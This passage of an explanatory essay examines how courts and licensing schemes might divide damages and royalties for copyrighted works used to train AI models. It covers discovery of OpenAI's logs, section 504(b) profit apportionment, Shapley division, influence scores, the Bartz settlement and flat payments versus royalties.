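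The expert could reduce the computation by scoring only a shortlist, which might contain the calendar library, every copy the expert can find, other calendar projects and a large random sample of code for comparison. The expert would first have to search the whole dataset for renamed copies, because any copy missing from the shortlist could make the library look less important than it was.

The dispute over OpenAI's logs shows why it matters who runs the search. OpenAI wanted to search a 20-million-conversation sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Law360 reported in January 2026 that Judge Stein had upheld an order to produce the whole sample. In March, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over another 88 million output logs that predated its filtering for protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for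 OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two productions total 108 million, the number the authors later searched.

Sometimes the training data no longer exists. The authors suing OpenAI say it deleted its files from LibGen, a pirate library, in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns. OpenAI acknowledges using LibGen books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Without those files or a matching copy, nobody can calculate those models' gradients on the actual training examples. A judge also set aside an order to share the in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, so the authors did not get them (Law360). Under the civil procedure rules, a court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party should have preserved the evidence and meant to deprive the other side of it.

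The fairest arrangement may be for the court to appoint a neutral expert, as Judge Pratt did with Randall Davis in *Altai*. Any federal judge can do this. Both sides could agree on the method and the shortlist, and the expert could run the calculation on the developer's machines. The developer would still know its system best, so the expert would need to be able to question its engineers.

### How much profit comes from one library?

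If the programmer wins, section 504(b) of the Copyright Act lets the programmer recover actual damages, plus any of the developer's profits that are attributable to the infringement and not already counted in those damages. The programmer needs to prove only the developer's gross revenue. The developer must then prove its deductible expenses and how much of the profit came from anything other than the library.

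Courts limit the first step. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), Gap had used a designer's eyewear in an advertisement without permission. The Second Circuit held that the designer couldn't rely on the company's total revenue alone, because the revenue must be reasonably connected to the infringement.

The infringer bears the burden of separating the profits, so the developer has the most reason to offer attribution evidence here. Suppose a coding assistant earns $50 million in profit and one in 50,000 logged sessions included the infringing function. If every session is equally profitable, $1,000 of the profit is attributable to those outputs. The developer can calculate this from the logs without an influence function.

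It becomes much harder if the court finds that the model itself is a copy, since every sale then uses the infringing copy. The developer would argue that nearly all the profit comes from its engineers, its computers and the rest of the training data. Retraining without the library could support that argument if users couldn't tell the two models apart. But an influence score measures a change in loss, and there is no fixed rate for converting loss into dollars, since a model could become a thousand times less likely to write one exact function and still keep all its customers.

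The developer's expert would also have to satisfy Rule 702. In a Delaware AI copyright suit, almost certainly *Ross*, the judge admitted most of the experts in 2024 but excluded a defence expert on profits who had relied on simplified data and hypotheticals about income (Law360's *Expert Testimony In AI Copyright Suit Largely Admitted By Judge* (2024)). An influence score multiplied by revenue would be open to the same objection.

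Owners can often avoid this problem by choosing statutory damages, which a court sets for each infringed work without tracing any profits. But they generally have to register the work before the infringement begins or within three months of publishing it. Many open-source programmers never register their work, so they may have to rely on section 504(b). Their actual damages may be small too if they give the code away. Some also sell commercial licences, though, and the price of those would be good evidence of what the developer should have paid.

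### Dividing money among many works

Section 504(b) covers what one owner can recover from one infringer, but a royalty system has to divide a sum among everyone whose work went into the model. Removing one work at a time is a poor way to do this because works can overlap.

Suppose a model trained on two calendar libraries, A and B, earns $80,000 more than a model trained on neither. With only A it would earn $60,000 more, and with only B, $40,000 more. Removing A therefore costs $40,000, and removing B costs $20,000. Those losses add up to $60,000, which leaves $20,000 of the $80,000 attributed to neither library.

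The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. Add the works in every possible order, record how much each one contributes when it arrives, and take the average. If $v$ is the value of the model trained on a given set of works, A's share is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big].$$

A contributes $60,000 if it comes first and $40,000 if it comes second, so it gets the average, $50,000. B contributes $40,000 if it comes first and $20,000 if it comes second, so it gets $30,000. The shares now add up to the full $80,000.

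Shapley division requires the value of four possible models for two works and about a million for twenty, so any real system would use approximations, and its results would include their errors. Shapley division also rewards duplicates, as equal division did with the ten copies of a passage. If B's owner had uploaded nine copies of A instead of B, and the total were still $80,000, the owner of A would get $8,000 and the copier $72,000.

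Influence that is common to all outputs causes a different problem. Suppose a service pays $1 for each of 1,000 outputs and divides each dollar among the sources in proportion to their influence. A programming tutorial scores 9 on every output. The calendar library scores 1 on 990 of them and 91 on the 10 that contain calendar functions. The tutorial gets about $892 and the library about $108, of which only about $9 comes from the calendar functions. The service therefore pays mostly for general usefulness, even if no output contains a line from the tutorial.

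Subtracting each work's average score would reverse this. The tutorial would get nothing, the library would get the $10 paid for the calendar functions, and nobody would have a claim to the other $990. The right result depends on what the payment is for. The tutorial deserves its $892 if the payment is for helping to build a useful model, but that amount would be absurd as damages for copied expression.

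The size of this effect depends on the method. In Han and colleagues' music study, the global part accounted for 65% of the variation in one method's scores on one model and 4% in another's. A composer's income could therefore depend heavily on which method the service picked. If rankings differ between training runs as much as Lee and colleagues found, it could also depend on the random seed.

### Flat payments or royalties?

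Most of the money so far has been paid without anyone measuring influence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before legal fees. Every book counted equally, whether it was a bestseller or an obscure monograph. That suited the claim, which was about downloading pirated books and didn't depend on how much each book had influenced the model.

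The parties needed a reliable list of books, not a score for each one. Pirate libraries can make such lists easier to compile. The *Order on Class Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Books3 supplied each book's text with a filename, so people could easily rebuild the separate files. The

 class in the settlement covered books from two other collections. Paying for a collection of code in this way would be much harder if it were split into anonymous snippets.

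Licences are often priced in simple units too. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI training licence. An October 2026 brief by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, cites deals covering news, photographs and music as evidence of a market for training licences. The price in such a deal is probably more useful to a court than an influence score, since it shows what a willing buyer paid. But it may be a poor guide to the value of one small library if the buyer paid for a huge archive or for daily news.

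Levies remove even the need for a list of uses. Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, US sellers of digital audio recorders and blank media pay a percentage of the price into a fund. The fund pays musicians and music companies according to sales and airplay, and nobody tracks who copied which song. An AI levy could similarly charge model revenue and base payments on sales, downloads or another public measure.

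Supporters of attribution-based royalties argue that flat payments don't reflect how much each work contributes. If every book earns the same amount, the simplest way to earn more is to produce more books, which AI has made very easy. Royalties based on influence could reward work that improves models, even when nobody can hear or see its influence in the output. Deng and colleagues make this argument for music. STIM, the Swedish music rights society, began trying this approach in 2025 with a licence that requires AI companies to use attribution software to connect outputs with songs.

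Flat payments are cheap and predictable, and an author can check them without access to the model. If royalties were based on influence scores, an author whose royalty fell from $3,000 to $40 after the developer retrained its model would have no practical way to find out whether the work had become less useful or the scores were noise. Developers would also control the data behind the payments, and some owners would write files to raise their scores.

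On current evidence, flat payments are better for individual works. Attribution is more promising for dividing money between large groups of works, because Lee and colleagues found that broad types of training data had much more consistent effects than single blocks of text. A licensing body could use retraining to decide how much of a fund should go to code and how much to fiction, and divide each part by downloads or sales. Copyright owners and developers could agree to this in a contract, or Congress could require it. A judge applying section 504(b) would still have to ask how much profit came from infringing a particular work.
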